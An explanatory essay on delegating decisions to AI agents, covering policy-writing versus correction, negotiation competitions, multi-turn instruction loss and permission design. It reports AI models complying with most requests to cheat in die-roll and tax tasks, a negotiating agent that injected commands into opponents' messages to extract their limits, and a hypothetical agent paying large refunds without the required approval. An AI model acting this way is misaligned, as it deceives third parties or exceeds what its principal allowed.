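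Acting through an agent could have its own effect, but these experiments rarely isolate it. To do so, a researcher would need people to see the actual offer and then tell an agent how to respond. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* comes close to this. In it, 150 pairs of people drove robotic vehicles remotely. Automatic braking made drivers behave more altruistically, for example by giving way, even though they were still driving in the moment. But the brakes changed what the cars did as well as how people felt about driving them.

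The effect may also depend on how much the agent decides. As Fernández Domingos and colleagues recount, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found that people who chose a human delegate to give money away tended to choose one who gave little, and could then avoid feeling responsible. That feeling is harder to avoid when the principal writes the exact contribution on a form, but may be easier to avoid when the agent receives only a broad goal.

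**Being bound to a plan** matters most in the collective-risk game, where players have time to react to one another. If the agent can't change its plan during the game, the principal can't stop contributing out of anger, but also can't add the coin the group still needs in the last round. The researchers call such agents commitment devices because they hold the principal to a plan, but the agents have the strategic effect of a commitment only if the other players can see the plan before they move.

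### When the other side can see the policy

The ultimatum game shows how much visibility matters. Suppose a proposer has 10 dollars to divide in whole dollars and cares only about money. He can't see the responder's policy, but he knows how people usually respond. He thinks that 40 percent would accept 2 dollars, 70 percent would accept 3, 95 percent would accept 4 and everyone would accept 5. His expected earnings are then

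- 0.40 × 8 = 3.20 dollars if he offers 2
- 0.70 × 7 = 4.90 dollars if he offers 3
- 0.95 × 6 = 5.70 dollars if he offers 4
- 1.00 × 5 = 5.00 dollars if he offers 5.

He offers 4 dollars, whatever this responder has told her agent to do. But if he can see her policy and knows she can't change it, he offers the smallest amount her agent will accept.

| Lowest offer the agent accepts | Responder gets with a hidden policy | Responder gets with a visible policy |
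|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar | 4 dollars | 1 dollar |
| 4 dollars | 4 dollars | 4 dollars |
| 6 dollars | Nothing | 6 dollars |

A lenient policy is safe when it is hidden but invites a low offer when it is visible. A demanding policy costs the responder 4 dollars when it is hidden and gains her 2 dollars when it is visible. A responder who wants only money should therefore write a different policy for each situation, even though her preferences are the same in both.

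The visible policy has this effect only if the proposer believes it is binding. If the responder can reprogram her agent after seeing the offer, a proposer who thinks she wants money can offer 1 dollar and expect her to lower her demand. Real proposers may also refuse to give in to a policy they consider greedy, even if refusing costs them money.

People can work out an agent's policy even if nobody publishes it. If a shop owner keeps the refund rules private, customers who deal with the agent repeatedly can still learn which requests it accepts. They may then change what they ask for, much as players in one of the car experiments changed their programs after seeing how others behaved.

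*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the collective-risk paper, suggests that players could tell each other which agents they had chosen, as a kind of pledge. This would help people who want to share the cost, because they could spot a shortfall before the game began. But a selfish player could exploit it. Suppose one of six players shows the others, before they choose, that her agent will never contribute. The other five can still reach 120 units by giving 24 each, which leaves each of them with 16. If they refuse and nobody contributes, each can expect to keep only 4. If they care only about money, they should pay, and she keeps all 40.

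## Rules, examples, goals and plain-language instructions

The agents in these games usually followed a form that covered every case they could face. Most instructions to AI agents are looser. A shop owner could write a rule for each kind of refund request, but could also show the agent some past decisions, give it a goal such as keeping refunds low, or explain in plain language what the shop wants. The agent may understand some of these kinds of instruction better than others, and the owner may ask for different things depending on which kind they use.

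### Reporting die rolls through a machine

In a study published in Nature in September 2025, Köbis and colleagues used a task in which participants could earn more by lying. A computer rolled a die ten times, and participants earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten 6s earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States either to do the reporting themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

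| How people reported | What someone had to do to cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Typed in each result themselves | Type a higher number than the one on the screen | About 95 percent |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls | Write a higher number next to a roll | About 75 percent |
| Chose one of three sets of training examples | Choose a set with inflated reports | About 50 percent |
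| Set a goal on a dial | Move the dial away from "maximize accuracy" | About 15 percent |

Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the lie. Someone who writes rules has to state that a 1 should be reported as a 6, whereas turning a dial towards "maximize profit" lets her leave the method to the program and tell herself she never asked it to lie.

The 15 percent figure partly reflects how the researchers defined honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have looked honest 14 percent of the time. But random settings can't explain how much people cheated. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent, compared with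 the one in six expected if they had chosen among the dishonest settings at random. The main results also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

### Why written rules lowered honesty

The six-rule form was effectively a strategy method, since it required a binding answer for every possible roll. Honesty fell from 95 to 75 percent with this form. Köbis and colleagues had not expected a drop, because people who write rules have to be as explicit about a lie as people who report for themselves.

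The result held up in a second experiment with 801 people, where those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever kind of instruction they had to give, and their honesty rates were close to those in the first experiment. People who used the dial were again much less honest than those who used the rules.

One possible reason for the drop is that a rule isn't false when someone writes it. A person who sees a 3 and types 6 contradicts what is on the screen, while a person who writes 6 in the row for 3 only describes what should happen later. A lie on the form also pays more. Changing a single 1 to a 6 gains 5 cents, but a rule that does this applies to every 1 in ten rolls. There are 10 ÷ 6 of them on average, so the rule gains about 8 cents.

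Concern for self-image would not necessarily make people more honest in advance here. In Chen and Schonger's explanation, a principled answer costs little only when the case is unlikely to arise. Each row had an 84 percent chance of applying at least once, so honesty about the lower numbers would probably cost money.

The experiment can't separate the effect of deciding in advance from the effect of using a machine, because nobody filled in the six rows without a program to carry them out. In de Melo and colleagues' ultimatum game, people who filled in a form made similar choices with or without an agent. Lying may be different, since some of the blame can fall on the program that makes the false report.

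### Asking for dishonesty in plain language

Plain-language instructions produced results closer to those from the rules than to those from the dial, even though people can be as vague as they like in plain language. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for both a human agent and a chatbot. Judging by what the writers said they wanted, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The writers didn't ask the chatbot for significantly more cheating than the human.

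The dial may have led to more cheating because it offered profit as a ready-made option, while people writing their own instructions had to bring up profit themselves. If so, adding a "maximize profit" setting could do more harm than letting people write freely.

Human and machine agents differed more in how they responded to these requests. The 975 people recruited as agents earned a bonus for matching what the principal wanted. When principals asked for full cheating, human agents complied 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 93 percent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In a similar experiment, people could underreport income to avoid a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents complied with 26 percent of requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61 percent.

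In the tax experiment, human agents and GPT-4 refused outright equally often, each declaring all the income in 35 percent of these cases. Human agents declared part of it in another 39 percent, while GPT-4 did so in only 4 percent. Many people seem to have looked for a compromise between obeying and being honest.

The GPT-4 results come from a version dated November 2023. In further die-roll tests in December 2024 and January 2025, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent. These models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

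The researchers also tried adding warnings. The most effective one prohibited the model from misreporting die rolls under any circumstances and came at the end of the principal's own instructions. This specific rule worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity, but somebody had to foresee the problem to write it.

### Describing a preference or showing it

The training examples in the die-roll experiment were ready-made, but a principal can also give an agent a record of her own choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether such a record works better than written instructions. Their 267 participants made 13 choices between pairs of gambles, wrote instructions for an AI agent with those choices in view, and then made 13 new choices themselves. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the earlier choices, another received the written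 instructions, and each predicted the new choices.

The copy with the earlier choices was right 74 percent of the time, and the copy with the instructions 71 percent. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a choice out of 13. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. Both percentages probably overstate how much the agents learned about each person, because some of the gambles were so easy that most people would make the same choice.

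The main difficulty seems to have been putting preferences into words. When an AI wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the record of choices. Compared with the record of their choices, people's own instructions did worst when their attitude to risk changed with the odds. Someone might prefer a sure 30 dollars to an 80 percent chance of 45 dollars, but prefer a 20 percent chance of 45 dollars to a 25 percent chance of 30. If she tells her agent that she likes to play safe, her instruction fits the first choice but not the second.

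About half the participants did better with an agent based on their past choices, a quarter did better with one based on their instructions, and the rest did equally well with either. When they had to pick one agent to act for them, they chose the better one about as often as if they had guessed.

A shop owner's past refund decisions are direct responses, and some may be refusals the owner made in anger and later regretted. An agent that learns from the record may copy those too. This experiment couldn't reveal that disadvantage of past choices because the gambles gave nobody a reason to get angry.

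### How much depends on the writer

Two people who want the same thing can write instructions that produce very different results. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that haggled over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. At a price of $20,500, the seller's agent would gain $2,500 and the buyer's agent $1,500. If the agents didn't agree, neither gained anything.

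Each participant wrote one set of instructions for buying and one for selling, and earned a bonus based on the average gain. They could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting. Since everyone had the same goal, differences in taste shouldn't have affected the results, unlike in the ultimatum game, where two responders may fill in different forms because they care about different things.

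The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person. Many of the agents' negotiations ended with no deal or an even split, but the outcomes of the rest varied widely. The text of the instructions explained about 63 percent of the variation. The instruction writers' personal characteristics explained about 17 percent, although the agents had no information about them. Switching to better models made little difference.

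Imas and colleagues use "machine fluency" to mean the ability to write instructions that get an agent to pursue one's goal. They worry that it could become a new source of inequality, since people with less of it would get worse deals from the same technology. They also describe a "specification hazard", which arises because no set of instructions can cover everything and the principal can't see exactly what the model is trying to achieve when it fills in the rest. An employer can often deal with gaps in a contract by giving a worker a share of the profits, but a principal can't rely on pay to align an AI agent's aims with her own.

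Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions before they wrote their own. *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, describes bad instructions as setting strict limits, such as a minimum price, and good ones as explaining a strategy and overall goals. This distinction fits the problem the writers faced, because a minimum price determines which offers a selling agent should refuse, but not what it should ask for first or how quickly it should lower its price.

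### What successful negotiators wrote

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger competition that provides more evidence about which instructions work. In it, 278 people designed negotiating agents, which then negotiated with one another about 180,000 times. The designers could practise on the sale of a lamp and on a rental agreement, but didn't know the final tasks, which included the sale of a chair and an employment contract. They couldn't write down what to do in every case, so they needed instructions that would work in unfamiliar ones. Selten's students had a similar problem when they wrote one strategy for a huge range of games.

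The researchers used GPT-4.5 to score each agent's instructions for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (firmness and concern for one's own interests). Agents with warmer instructions earned more overall because they reached more deals, although they earned less per deal in negotiations over several issues. Agents with more dominant instructions got better terms but more often failed to reach a deal. To illustrate with invented numbers, a warm agent that takes 45 percent of the gains and makes a deal 80 percent of the time averages 36 percent of the possible gains, while a dominant agent that takes 55 percent but makes a deal only 60 percent of the time averages 33 percent.

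The instructions with the best all-round results told the agent to prepare before negotiating. It had to clarify its role and goals, work out what each item was worth, set a price range and a walk-away point, consider what the other side wanted, and then choose a strategy. The designer specified these planning steps but left the plan itself to the agent. This agent reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked near the top for both what it won and how satisfied its opponents were.

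The agent that won the largest share for itself slipped commands into its messages, which made opposing agents reveal what they were willing to offer. This trick wouldn't work on people. The agent's opponents rated it among the worst in the competition.

These comparisons don't prove that warmth or preparation caused the success, because designers chose their own instructions, and the more skilled ones may have done other things well too. To test for cause, researchers could add a warm sentence or a preparation step to a random half of the entries and run the negotiations again.

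### Letting the model draft the strategy

People who struggle to write a complete policy can have a model write one and then check it. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, tried the drafting step with a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds:

1. They asked GPT-4o for a strategy in plain language that was aggressive, cooperative or neutral.
2. GPT-4o turned the strategy into a computer program.
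3. The programs played against one another.

A person can read such a strategy and test the program against different opponents before using it. This isn't possible when a model decides each move during play.

When GPT-4o was asked to be neutral, it wrote strategies that behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. How the researchers asked for a strategy also changed which attitude did best. In one version, GPT-4o criticised and rewrote its first draft. In another, it wrote a strategy for a realistic situation, such as trade talks, and then adapted it to the game. The table shows average points per round against an aggressive opponent. Each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

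| How GPT-4o wrote the strategy | Aggressive strategy earned | Cooperative strategy earned |
|---|---|---|
| In one draft | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| With criticism and a rewrite | 2.20 | 2.53 |
| By way of a realistic situation | 1.65 | 2.08 |

A principal who expected aggressive opponents would therefore want an aggressive strategy from the single-draft method and a cooperative one from the others. She probably wouldn't discover this by reading one draft, and would have to run several drafts against test opponents that sometimes defect.

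The experiment didn't include people who had to approve a strategy and live with the results, so we don't know how many faults they would catch. A draft may also influence the person who checks it, as with the shop owner who approves a reply that looks reasonable.

The model can also ask questions before it writes anything. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Their answers went into the instructions for each person's trading agent. An interview can bring up things a person wouldn't have thought to mention, but only if the interviewer thinks of them.

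### Cases nobody wrote down

The strategy method requires participants to decide what they would do in every case they are shown, whereas people who instruct AI agents leave most cases unspecified, and often have to. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi, which would be of little use if it couldn't work out for itself how to reach the passenger's destination. The passenger supplies only a goal and perhaps some limits.

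When the instructions don't settle a case, the agent acts on its own reading of them. Ellis and Huang imagine a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, and whose agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The agent has done what she asked, but she also cared about the length of the journey and didn't think to say so.

A wish can also be hard to tell from a limit. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted an iPhone for 500 dollars. His agent bargained the price down from about 1,000 dollars to 900 and bought the phone. This was a modest success if the buyer meant that 500 would be nice, but a serious mistake if he had only 500 to spend.

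Even detailed rules can be read in different ways. Suppose a shop owner's policy refunds half the price of opened goods, and a customer opens a box to find the headphones broken. An agent that follows the wording offers half, while one that considers the rule's purpose may decide it is meant for customers who have changed their minds and offer a full refund. The owner would probably prefer the full refund here, but an agent that is free to depart from the wording may also do so when the owner meant the rule literally.

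People don't always agree about what an instruction means either. In the die-roll experiment, writers said they wanted cheating in about 25 percent of their instructions, while independent readers saw a request for cheating in 40 percent. Some writers may have played down what they wanted, and some readers may have seen hints that weren't there. In the tax experiment, when principals wanted their agents to hide only part of the income, human agents declared all of it 57 percent of the time and GPT-4 61 percent. Presumably, many of these principals had hinted at what they wanted, and the agents missed or ignored the hint.

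An agent can also err in the other direction by reading an instruction as permission for something the principal never allowed. Suppose a shop owner normally approves any refund above 200 dollars personally, and tells the agent to clear the backlog of requests by Friday. The agent might take this as permission to pay the large refunds without asking.

*OptAgent* (2026), which describes an AI system for running buildings, reports that ambiguous or incomplete requests led to early planning errors that carried through to later steps. Small models were less able to recover from these errors. When an agent misreads a request, it can also be hard to say who is responsible for the result. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out in a discussion of liability law that the user may not have fully chosen the harmful course of action, and the developer may not have foreseen it.

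Some gaps in instructions may be convenient for the principal. A manager who tells an agent to cut refunds by 20 percent, without saying how, may not have thought about honest customers with faulty goods. Or she may prefer not to know how the agent treats them, much as people in the die-roll experiment could ask for profit without mentioning lies. The instruction is the same either way, but the agent could ask her what to do about faulty goods. She would then have to give an answer she could be held to.

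## Writing the policy first or correcting the agent as it works

Most principals can write a partial policy. The shop owner will write something before the agent starts and will probably step in later. The owner has to decide how much to settle in advance and how much to leave until real customers appear.

### The case for writing first

An owner writing a policy can take time to think about opened headphones and ask a colleague's opinion, whereas a customer who has just sent a rude message may want an answer within minutes. In several experiments people punished more when they decided in the moment, and an owner may not want the agent to act on that kind of anger. When writing the policy, the owner also doesn't yet know who will gain or lose from a rule, which makes it harder to favour charming or persistent customers.

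A written rule also treats similar cases the same way. Suppose an owner decides each request personally, granting 80 percent of a certain kind on good days and 40 percent on bad days, and half of all days are bad. Two customers who send identical requests on different days, chosen at random, will get different answers 48 percent of the time. Under a written rule, they would get the same answer, though it could be wrong.

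Other people can read a policy before it affects anyone. A lawyer or an experienced employee might spot a bad rule, and the owner can test the policy on last year's requests. A series of corrections shows what the owner decided but often not why.

Finally, a policy saves attention. If an agent handles 1,000 requests a day and its owner spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, the reviews take more than eight hours a day. An owner who spent a working week writing a policy instead would recover that time in about five days.

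### The case for correcting

Real cases contain information that nobody had when the work began. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents 61 programming tasks in which a user's request grows in stages. In one, the user of a drawing program first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later asks for the connecting lines to follow when she drags a shape. Of the 147 groups of requirements that came after the opening request, 85 depended on something the earlier conversation didn't contain, so reading the first request more carefully wouldn't have revealed them. The researchers designed these stages, so the share may differ in ordinary work.

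A principal who corrects the agent as it works also doesn't have to imagine every case in advance. In the voting experiment, most people could interpret a split vote when they saw one but failed to anticipate it. Having a language model draft the policy may not solve this problem, because models also judge cases better than they list them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 when they judged whether a single answer was acceptable. When they had to list the acceptable answers beforehand, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Opus 0.08 lower. The models ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may have widened the gap.

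Correction can also stop small errors from adding up. Suppose a job has ten steps, the agent gets each one wrong 5 percent of the time, and any uncorrected error spoils the result. The agent will succeed about 60 percent of the time by itself, and about 78 percent if the principal catches and repairs half the errors as they occur. In the collective-risk game, nobody could repair a program during play, and groups of willing cooperators missed their target.

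### Advisors, coaches and delegates

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much control people want over an AI agent and how well they do with it. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately knew what each colour was worth to them. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as 7 red chips for 3 green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer chose one of them at random to make the trade.

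Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of help in each:

- An advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not change or veto it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash provided all three kinds of help, and players could decline it on any turn. Afterwards, 44 percent said they would choose the advisor if they played again, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach. The rest wanted no AI. Many who chose the advisor said they liked keeping control.

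Yet only the delegate showed any sign of making groups better off. The researchers measured how much each group's trades added to the value of its chips, as a share of the largest possible gain. Groups without AI in an earlier experiment had achieved 53.7 percent. Access to the delegate raised this by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the advisor. The delegate's effect was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.033), but not after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.10).

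The estimate also looks rather high. It puts groups with access to the delegate at about 62 percent, but players used the delegate for only about half their proposals, and simulated groups made up entirely of these agents reached 59.5 percent.

Zhu and colleagues think the advisor and coach helped less because people filtered out good suggestions. Among players who asked the advisor for a proposal, 29 percent changed it before sending it, and they more often made the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5 percent of players changed their own draft after hearing from the coach. When players had to accept or decline someone else's offer, they kept their original decision 96 percent of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite. People generally preferred small, even swaps, which seem fair but miss some of the possible gains.

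The trades themselves don't fit this explanation very well.

| Accepted trades | Advisor games | Delegate games |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed with AI help | 158, with an average gain of 3.20 | 160, with an average gain of 3.29 |
| Proposed without AI help | 157, with an average gain of 2.68 | 186, with an average gain of 3.11 |

Even after people's edits, trades proposed with the advisor's help were nearly as good as the delegate's. Almost nine-tenths of the difference in total gains came from trades that people proposed without help. Players asked the advisor for help with 55 percent of their proposals, compared with 48.5 percent for the delegate, so they didn't ignore the advisor more often than the delegate.

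The researchers suggest that the delegate's offers may have improved bargaining for the whole group. But the advisor games had just as many good AI-assisted trades without the same benefit. The researchers also suspect that stronger bargainers chose to play without the AI when the alternative was to hand it the whole decision. That would explain why the unassisted trades were better in delegate games, but not why the groups gained more in total.

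Time pressure may have put the advisor and coach at a disadvantage. The model took about 10 seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider its advice, while players using the delegate had nothing to review.

The experiment's conditions also favoured giving up control. The agent was better than people at this game and the experimenters had fixed what each chip was worth, so an edit could add little that the agent didn't know. But a shop owner who changes an agent's reply may be adding a goal the agent lacks, such as keeping a loyal customer. The small, even trades that people preferred might also have built trust in a longer relationship.

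Participants didn't write a policy either. The researchers had written the agent's instructions, and participants decided each turn whether to use the agent. The results therefore concern how much control to keep during the work, and can't show whether a policy written by the principal would do better than her corrections.

### When instructions arrive in pieces

An agent that receives corrections has to combine instructions from different parts of a conversation, and language models have often done this badly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete task instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one task, the user asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

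Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39 percent lower on average when the pieces arrived separately. When the models received the same pieces in a single message, they kept 95 percent of their original performance, so the new wording accounted for little of the drop. The models' best results fell only modestly, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled.

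Laban and Hayashi found that models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on that answer when new information arrived. Repeating all the instructions at the end helped only partly. On four of the tasks, it raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77 percent, compared with 93 percent when the model got all the instructions together at the start. They advise people to gather everything they have asked for and start a new conversation with it, which in effect turns a series of corrections back into a policy.

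The loss doesn't affect every task. When the researchers gave models a document to translate two sentences at a time, the models did about as well as when they received the whole text at once, because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one. A refund agent that handles each customer separately may likewise cope better than an agent that has to revise one long document.

When Laban's team repeated the tests on newer models, the loss had shrunk only from 39 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python programming. Training may reduce the problem much further. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to reach 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*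 (2026) recovered much of the loss by rewriting the user's messages to state more clearly what she wants.

Models can also follow standing instructions less accurately as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested how well mostly open-weight models followed rules about the form or style of their answers over 50 questions. When three rules came at the start, accuracy fell by 38 percent on average between the first answer and the last. When the rules came one at a time, it fell by 63 percent. Part of that larger drop is inevitable, because those conversations began with one rule and ended with three. But even once all three rules were in force, models followed them less accurately than when they had received them together.

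### Two coding tests that disagree

Tests of coding agents have had conflicting results on whether it is better to reveal requirements gradually. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 programming tasks. With full instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51 percent and GPT 5.5 solved 48 percent. With a simulated user who began vaguely and added requirements over about seven messages, they solved 27 and 25 percent, at two to three and a half times the cost. About a third of the problems identified in failed attempts were requirements from earlier messages that the agent had never carried out.

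Feng's team found the opposite. The 12 models in their study completed 40.3 percent of tasks with full instructions, 51.6 percent when requests came in stages, and 64.1 percent when the user also reported failures.

The quality of the feedback probably explains part of the disagreement. In Feng's experiment, each stage had a definite request, and the failure reports came from tests run on the program. Raghavendra's simulated user could read the code but not run it, and sometimes never mentioned a necessary requirement. Working in stages may therefore help a principal who makes precise requests and can check the results, but hurt one who starts with a vague request and judges the results by how they look.

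In Feng's comparison, agents also had more chances to work when requests came in stages. An agent with full instructions had one session and received no failure reports. To separate the benefit of gradual instructions from the benefit of extra attempts, researchers would have to give agents the same number of sessions and failure reports in both conditions.

Even with accurate reports, correction often failed. An agent that failed a stage got up to two attempts to fix the program, but only 15.4 percent of failed stages became fully correct. Later changes also broke 11.4 percent of the requirements the program had met. Allowing corrections increased the models' use of tokens, the units of text they process, by 47 percent.

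Small failure rates add up when a project goes through many rounds. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that most coding agents scored 22 to 40 points lower over several rounds than in single rounds that began with a correct program. The measure for several rounds stops at the first failure, so an agent that succeeds in 90 percent of individual rounds would get through ten in a row only about 35 percent of the time.

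Better agents may need less correction. *SWE-Together* (2026), which recreated real coding sessions with simulated users, reports that the best-performing agents needed the fewest corrections. In Feng's tests, failure reports raised the success rate of GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, by only 3 points because it already completed 69 percent of tasks without them. Hy3, the weakest model, also gained only 3 points, despite receiving about twice as many corrections. A small gain from correction can therefore mean that an agent needs little help or that it can't use the help it gets.

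### How often people approve and interrupt

As people gain experience with a coding agent, they let it do more without approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with around 750 did it in more than 40 percent.

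Experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that people stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. This seems plausible, but people who complete 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start than those who gave up earlier.

Users seem to interrupt rarely because they have changed their minds. The most common reason, in 32 percent of cases, was to provide missing technical information or a correction. In another 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5 percent the user changed the requirements. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, so the figures are approximate. They suggest that users correct coding agents less out of the anger or generosity that economists study than because the agent lacked facts or made mistakes.

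Most objections come after the agent has finished a turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, but in 45.7 percent they responded to its work with a correction, rejection or report of failure. These volunteers may be fussier than most users.

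Baumann's team also found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, while Anthropic found that Claude Code asked more often than people interrupted it. Both can be true because interruptions are rare. Anthropic also found that Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is useful because people supervise complex work less closely. With agents built by Anthropic's business customers and other developers, people had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67 percent on complex ones.

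### Permission at installation or at the moment of use

Phone permissions are an older example of deciding early versus deciding late. Early versions of Android listed everything an app might use, such as the phone's location, before the owner installed it. The owner could accept the whole list or do without the app. Later versions asked the owner for permission when an app first tried to use sensitive data.

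Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, tracked 131 people's phones for an average of 32 days. The phones occasionally asked their owners whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. People wanted to block 60 percent of these actions. Asking for permission at installation matched their answers only 25 percent of the time, while asking at first use matched them 84 percent of the time.

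This doesn't show that people make poor policies, because they had no chance to write one at installation, where they couldn't accept some permissions and refuse others. The comparison also treats the answer in the moment as correct, so we can't use it to judge whether that answer was wiser. And since the answers didn't block anything, people could refuse a request without losing a feature they liked.

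Many people's answers depended on whether they could see the app on the screen. Someone might let a map app use her location while she is looking for a street, but not while it is running in the background. A single answer at first use can't distinguish between these cases, even though she gives it in a real situation.

Asking every time would be impractical. Wijesekera's team estimated that asking about only 10 percent of requests would interrupt people every three minutes. Asking about all of them would therefore mean a question every 18 seconds. People who see too many questions get used to dismissing them.

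Questions asked in advance have the same problem. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) reports that apps asked for four permissions on average during installation, enough to raise concerns about habituation. According to *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021), people paid little attention to permission requests during installation and often misunderstood what they were granting. A principal who accepts a ready-made policy for an AI agent without reading it would be in much the same position.

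### Why correction differs from direct response

A principal who corrects an agent reacts to its draft, like the shop owner reading the reply about the headphones. In Zhu's experiment, players kept roughly seven in ten drafts, whether the AI or the player had written them. This is consistent with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point, but the drafts may also have been good, and players had little time to change them.

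A participant in a direct-response experiment has to answer before the game can continue, while a principal can stop paying attention. If the agent goes ahead unless she objects, it can't tell from her silence whether she agreed, was busy or never saw the draft. The developers in Baumann's study kept 65 percent of the agent's code when it wrote virtually everything, compared with 56 percent when they shared the writing. That could mean the code was better or that the developers checked it less. The second explanation is more worrying because the code written almost entirely by agents introduced about three times as many security flaws per line as the shared code.

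Some corrections come too late because an agent may act before anyone checks its work. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, nothing happens until the responder answers. Anthropic judged 0.8 percent of agents' actions to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, which is about 8,000 actions in its sample of nearly a million. Most turns in Claude Code were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1 percent lasted more than 45 minutes. A principal who checks only at the end of such a turn can still correct what the agent does next, but any email it sent during the turn has already gone out.

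For all these reasons, a record of corrections shows only part of what a principal would have chosen.

### Combining rules and corrections

Many arrangements use a policy for ordinary cases and leave the rest to be decided as they arise. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) describes how Android now grants low-risk permissions at installation and asks about those it classes as "dangerous" while the app is running. A shop owner could likewise let the agent pay refunds of up to 200 dollars and have it ask about larger ones. If 40 of the day's 1,000 requests are above that amount, reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes 20 minutes, compared with about eight hours for all 1,000. The limit won't catch an agent that wrongly refuses hundreds of small refunds, so the owner should also check a random sample of the smaller requests.

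An agent can also ask only when it is unsure. Wijesekera's team built a program that learned from people's earlier answers and the circumstances of each request. It decided by itself when it was confident and otherwise asked the owner. It made the right decision about 95 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for asking at first use, and needed less input from the owner. The danger is that an agent that is confident but wrong won't ask the owner.

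**A veto window** gives the principal time to stop an action before the agent carries it out. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agent show the user a planned trade and the reasons for it, then go ahead unless the user objects. They hope this would keep the benefits of delegation while giving people back a sense of control, but they haven't tested it. The delay achieves nothing if the principal never checks the planned actions, and she saves little effort if she feels she has to check them all. A refund can probably wait an hour for a veto, but an agent that blocks a stolen credit card may need to act at once.

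An owner who writes the rules in advance can also keep the right to stop the agent, so that they don't have to solve a problem as soon as they notice it. If the owner sees a strange series of refunds, they can halt the refunds immediately, find out what happened, and then change the policy. This keeps some of the calm of writing in advance because the owner doesn't have to invent a new rule under pressure, but customers with valid claims have to wait while the agent is stopped.

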